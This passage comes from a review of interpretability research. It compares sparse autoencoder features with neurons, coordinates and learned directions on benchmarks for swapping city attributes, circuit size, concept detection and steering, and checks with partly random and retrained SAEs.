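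The cities come from RAVEL, an existing dataset. The other tasks are multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, easy school science questions, two-digit addition, and sentences in which the model has to work out who received something. Across its two parts, the benchmark covers Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, but for this test it reports SAE results only on Llama and Gemma.

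Mueller and colleagues used labelled examples to train masks that select which SAE features or plain coordinates to swap. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the labels to learn new directions for the variable instead of choosing among existing ones. The percentages below are averages over layers for the city task.

| What the swap changes | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
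|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (DAS) | 75 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Selected coordinates | 66 | 53 | 54 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 49 | 53 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| The whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 47 |

Half of the questions concern the swapped attribute and half don't, so a method that swaps either nothing or everything about the city should score about 50%. Against that baseline, even the learned directions separate these attributes only moderately well. Coordinates lead features by 1 to 4 points here and by 6 to 14 points on the two multiple-choice tasks. Coordinates have the higher average in all 16 comparisons with SAE features, although in the best layer the features lead by one point in three of them.

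Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" to mean any single dimension of a hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinear function acts on it. The "neurons" in these comparisons are residual-stream coordinates, as in Fereidouni and colleagues' study, not MLP neurons.

The benchmark shows that someone with labelled examples can find the country or continent in the plain residual stream at least as well as in an SAE's features. Using those labels to learn a direction from scratch works better than either. The benchmark doesn't show that a single coordinate matches a concept. Its score doesn't reward using few units, so the mask could select hundreds of coordinates that mean nothing individually.

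Chaudhary and Geiger used the city test earlier, in 2024, to evaluate how well public SAEs for GPT-2 Small separate a city's country from its continent. Mueller and colleagues cite this work as one of the sources for selecting units with a trained mask.

Since then, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) has reported that methods using nonlinear functions substantially improve results on this part of the benchmark. Some variables may therefore not lie along fixed directions, which would be a problem for neurons, SAE features and DAS.

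### How few neurons a grammatical task needs

Arora and colleagues did use real MLP neurons, and measured how many units a task required. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which the model should continue with "are" and "is" respectively. They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that can do the task when everything else is held at its average value.

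They ranked the units on 300 pairs, kept the top k, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. If m is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

For example, if m is 5 for the full model, 1 with every unit at its average and 4.6 with only the circuit working normally, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. Arora and colleagues also switched off the circuit and left the rest of the model working. If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the same ratio should be close to 0 in this test.

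How neurons compared with SAE features depended on the ranking method. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path much as Han and colleagues' neuron search does, the neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues then tried RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers while it computes the gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the gap to SAE features closed. That is a very small fraction of the almost 460,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, though the figure of 200 counts one neuron at two token positions as two units.

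The study used the same labelled pairs and ranking methods for neurons and SAE features. The comparison was still not quite on equal terms, because the SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, not on the MLP activations. The study therefore shows that neurons can match the available SAEs, but an SAE trained on the MLP activations might still have needed fewer units.

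A small circuit can contain units that people can't name. The agreement sentences vary little except whether the noun is singular or plural, so a neuron that responds to plural nouns, tax forms and Korean text can be included in the circuit for its response to plurals alone. Counting the circuit's units wouldn't reveal the other two responses.

The automatic descriptions of the neurons in a 500-unit circuit illustrate this. One of the most important neurons at the subject noun is described in terms of the token "podem", a Portuguese verb form. Other descriptions mention the word "Times" or production processes. Arora and colleagues looked at the texts behind several descriptions and consider the labels relevant to the task. The "podem" neuron activates negatively on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less tidy but seem to respond to plural verb forms in Spanish and Portuguese.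 Recognising these patterns required knowing what to look for.

They had more success naming neurons on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

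Those neurons can be named and have the effects their names suggest, so neurons can capture more than text patterns. But the researchers chose 23 of 257 by hand because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Features against simpler ways of finding and adding a concept

Someone who already has labelled examples of anger may need neither neurons nor features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the steering benchmark mentioned earlier, compares SAEs with methods that learn from such examples. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini helped to produce 144 training examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

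The benchmark tests detection and steering. In detection, a method scores new texts for the presence of the concept. The test texts include hard cases that use a related word in a different sense. The result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept, and a language model rates the answers from 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each method and concept, using half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

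| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by labels | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | yes | 0.914 | – |

LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. The mean difference is the kind of steering vector Han and colleagues used.

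For detection, choosing the feature with labelled examples instead of by its published description closes nine tenths of the gap to the mean difference. So SAEs did badly here largely because the descriptions pointed to the wrong features, or described the right ones badly. The benchmark is harsh on SAEs because each concept is itself the published description of an SAE feature. If that description is wrong, the other methods can still learn the concept from examples or follow it in a prompt, but the SAE has to use that feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are biased towards single tokens and often miss more abstract concepts.

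On AxBench, counting words detects the concepts nearly as well as the best methods. A high detection score there is therefore weak evidence that a feature has captured more than a text pattern.

Using labels to choose features did not improve steering. The features that best detected a concept steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, as expected if a feature's activations are a poor guide to its effect. The mean difference scored higher than the SAE on average, but both scored far below prompting and fine-tuning. The combined rating is a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so these low averages mean that many answers scored zero on at least one rating.

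AxBench's tables show that these SAE features worked poorly compared with prompting. The tables have no results for neurons, and MLP neurons might have worked even worse.

### Better-chosen features narrow the gap

Jørgensen and Hansen offered what they call a partial rebuttal in May 2026. They reran the original test on 100 randomly chosen features with published descriptions and got results largely consistent with AxBench's. Then they replaced the descriptions with labels that people had assigned.

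Their labels were the tags that users give to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. A feature counts as present in a post if it is active on more than a certain share τ of the tokens. For each pair of a feature and a tag, they calculated

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN)

with the best value of τ. TP is the number of posts with both the feature and the tag, FP the number with only the feature, and FN the number with only the tag. The weight w adjusts for how common the tag is. They set it as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag, so even a few false alarms ruin a feature's score. They dropped tags that appeared fewer than 50 times, removed features with a very low value on Arad and colleagues' output score, and kept the 50 best pairs.

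In Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features matched AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, but prompting still did better. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so features chosen for when they activate mostly had the intended effect on the output. Features from the new selection also steered better than random ones when both kept their old published descriptions, so the improvement came partly from better features and not just from better descriptions.

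Calling the result "on par with LoRA" is generous, though, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts and the SAE scores come from Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did clearly better on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too if Jørgensen and Hansen had trained it on them. They also kept only the best 50 pairs, so every tested tag already had a well-matched feature. There may be no such feature for another concept someone wants to edit, such as anger.

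Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength separately for each feature, and say that AxBench used one strength for all features. But in the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength for each concept, so separate tuning is unlikely to explain the gain.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Heap and colleagues had trained ordinary SAEs on random language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead trained partly random SAEs on real language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the study that Hoang and colleagues cite.

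They first tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, mixed about 20 of them into each example, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features each. When all directions were equally common, three of the SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the directions; one found only 3. The fourth, the TopK SAE, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, which is more realistic, TopK found 43% and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common directions. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well without finding the directions that produced it, and it is most likely to miss the rare ones.

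For real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with one of three restrictions:

- The feature directions are random and stay fixed.
- The feature directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.
- The weights that determine when each feature activates are random and stay fixed, apart from the threshold.

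| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding labelled concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test is based on RAVEL, the city data that Mueller and colleagues also used. If dictionaries with random parts, plain coordinates and trained features all change city facts about equally well, their success may come mostly from the labelled examples used to select the units.

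These baselines aren't as random as they sound, however, because the rest of each SAE trains as usual. The figure for variance explained also appears to come from the version whose directions can move, and a cosine of 0.8 lets them move a long way. A direction that starts at right angles to the one for anger can end up with a cosine of 0.6 to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.1. An SAE under a soft restriction can therefore still learn a good deal about the model.

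Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion still holds, because they claim only that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, not that it hasn't found any. A comparison that favours features over neurons therefore needs another control, an edit made with a partly random SAE and chosen using the same labels.

### Whether the same features turn up again

A model's neurons are fixed, but its features depend on the SAE, and retraining the SAE may produce different ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million.

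The features of two SAEs were paired one to one to maximise their total cosine similarity. This gives every feature a partner, even if the two have little in common, so a strict match also requires the partners to point in similar directions. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict match at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

The standard scores hardly reflected this. Reconstruction at 25 and 50 million tokens was very close to that of the full run. Interpretability scores and editing on RAVEL fluctuated, with no consistent benefit from more data. Two SAEs can thus score similarly while dividing the same activations into largely different features.

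The percentages compare runs with different amounts of data, so they don't measure how many features two equally long runs would share. But Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learned substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues, whom they also cite, interpret such differences as less serious, because the features that fail to recur contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

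So a good anger feature in one SAE isn't yet evidence that the model has a part for anger. Han and colleagues' result would be stronger if the search found a similar direction in several independently trained SAEs, and if editing each one changed the same words.

### Why the results can all be true

The studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they give the same name to different comparisons.

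| Study | What competed with features | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons, hundreds at once | stronger emotion in text | features ahead |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | removing facts | features ahead |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | residual-stream coordinates, one at a time | telling labelled concepts apart | features ahead |
| Mueller and colleagues | residual-stream coordinates, as a set | swapping a variable | coordinates slightly ahead |
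| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons, as a set | size of a circuit | about level |
| Wu and colleagues | mean differences, prompts, fine-tuning | detecting and adding a concept | features behind |

Fereidouni and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both tested residual-stream coordinates in Gemma-2-2B, with opposite results. Fereidouni and colleagues scored each coordinate separately and averaged the scores, while Mueller and colleagues used a mask that could combine any number of coordinates. If information about a country were spread over 200 coordinates, each would score poorly on its own, but swapping all 200 would still change the encoded country. Features can therefore be better than coordinates individually but have no advantage as a set.

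Access to labelled examples explains much of the remaining difference. An SAE learns its features without labels, so it can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. AxBench and the city task instead start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen and can illustrate with examples. A method that builds a direction from those examples has a clear advantage over one that must select from features it has already learned.

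None of the six studies compares MLP neurons with features of the same MLP activations on an open-ended concept such as anger, using the same labels, equal numbers of units and matched strengths. Chen and colleagues' removal test comes closest to comparing neurons and features from the same location in the model, but it concerns facts with a fixed answer.
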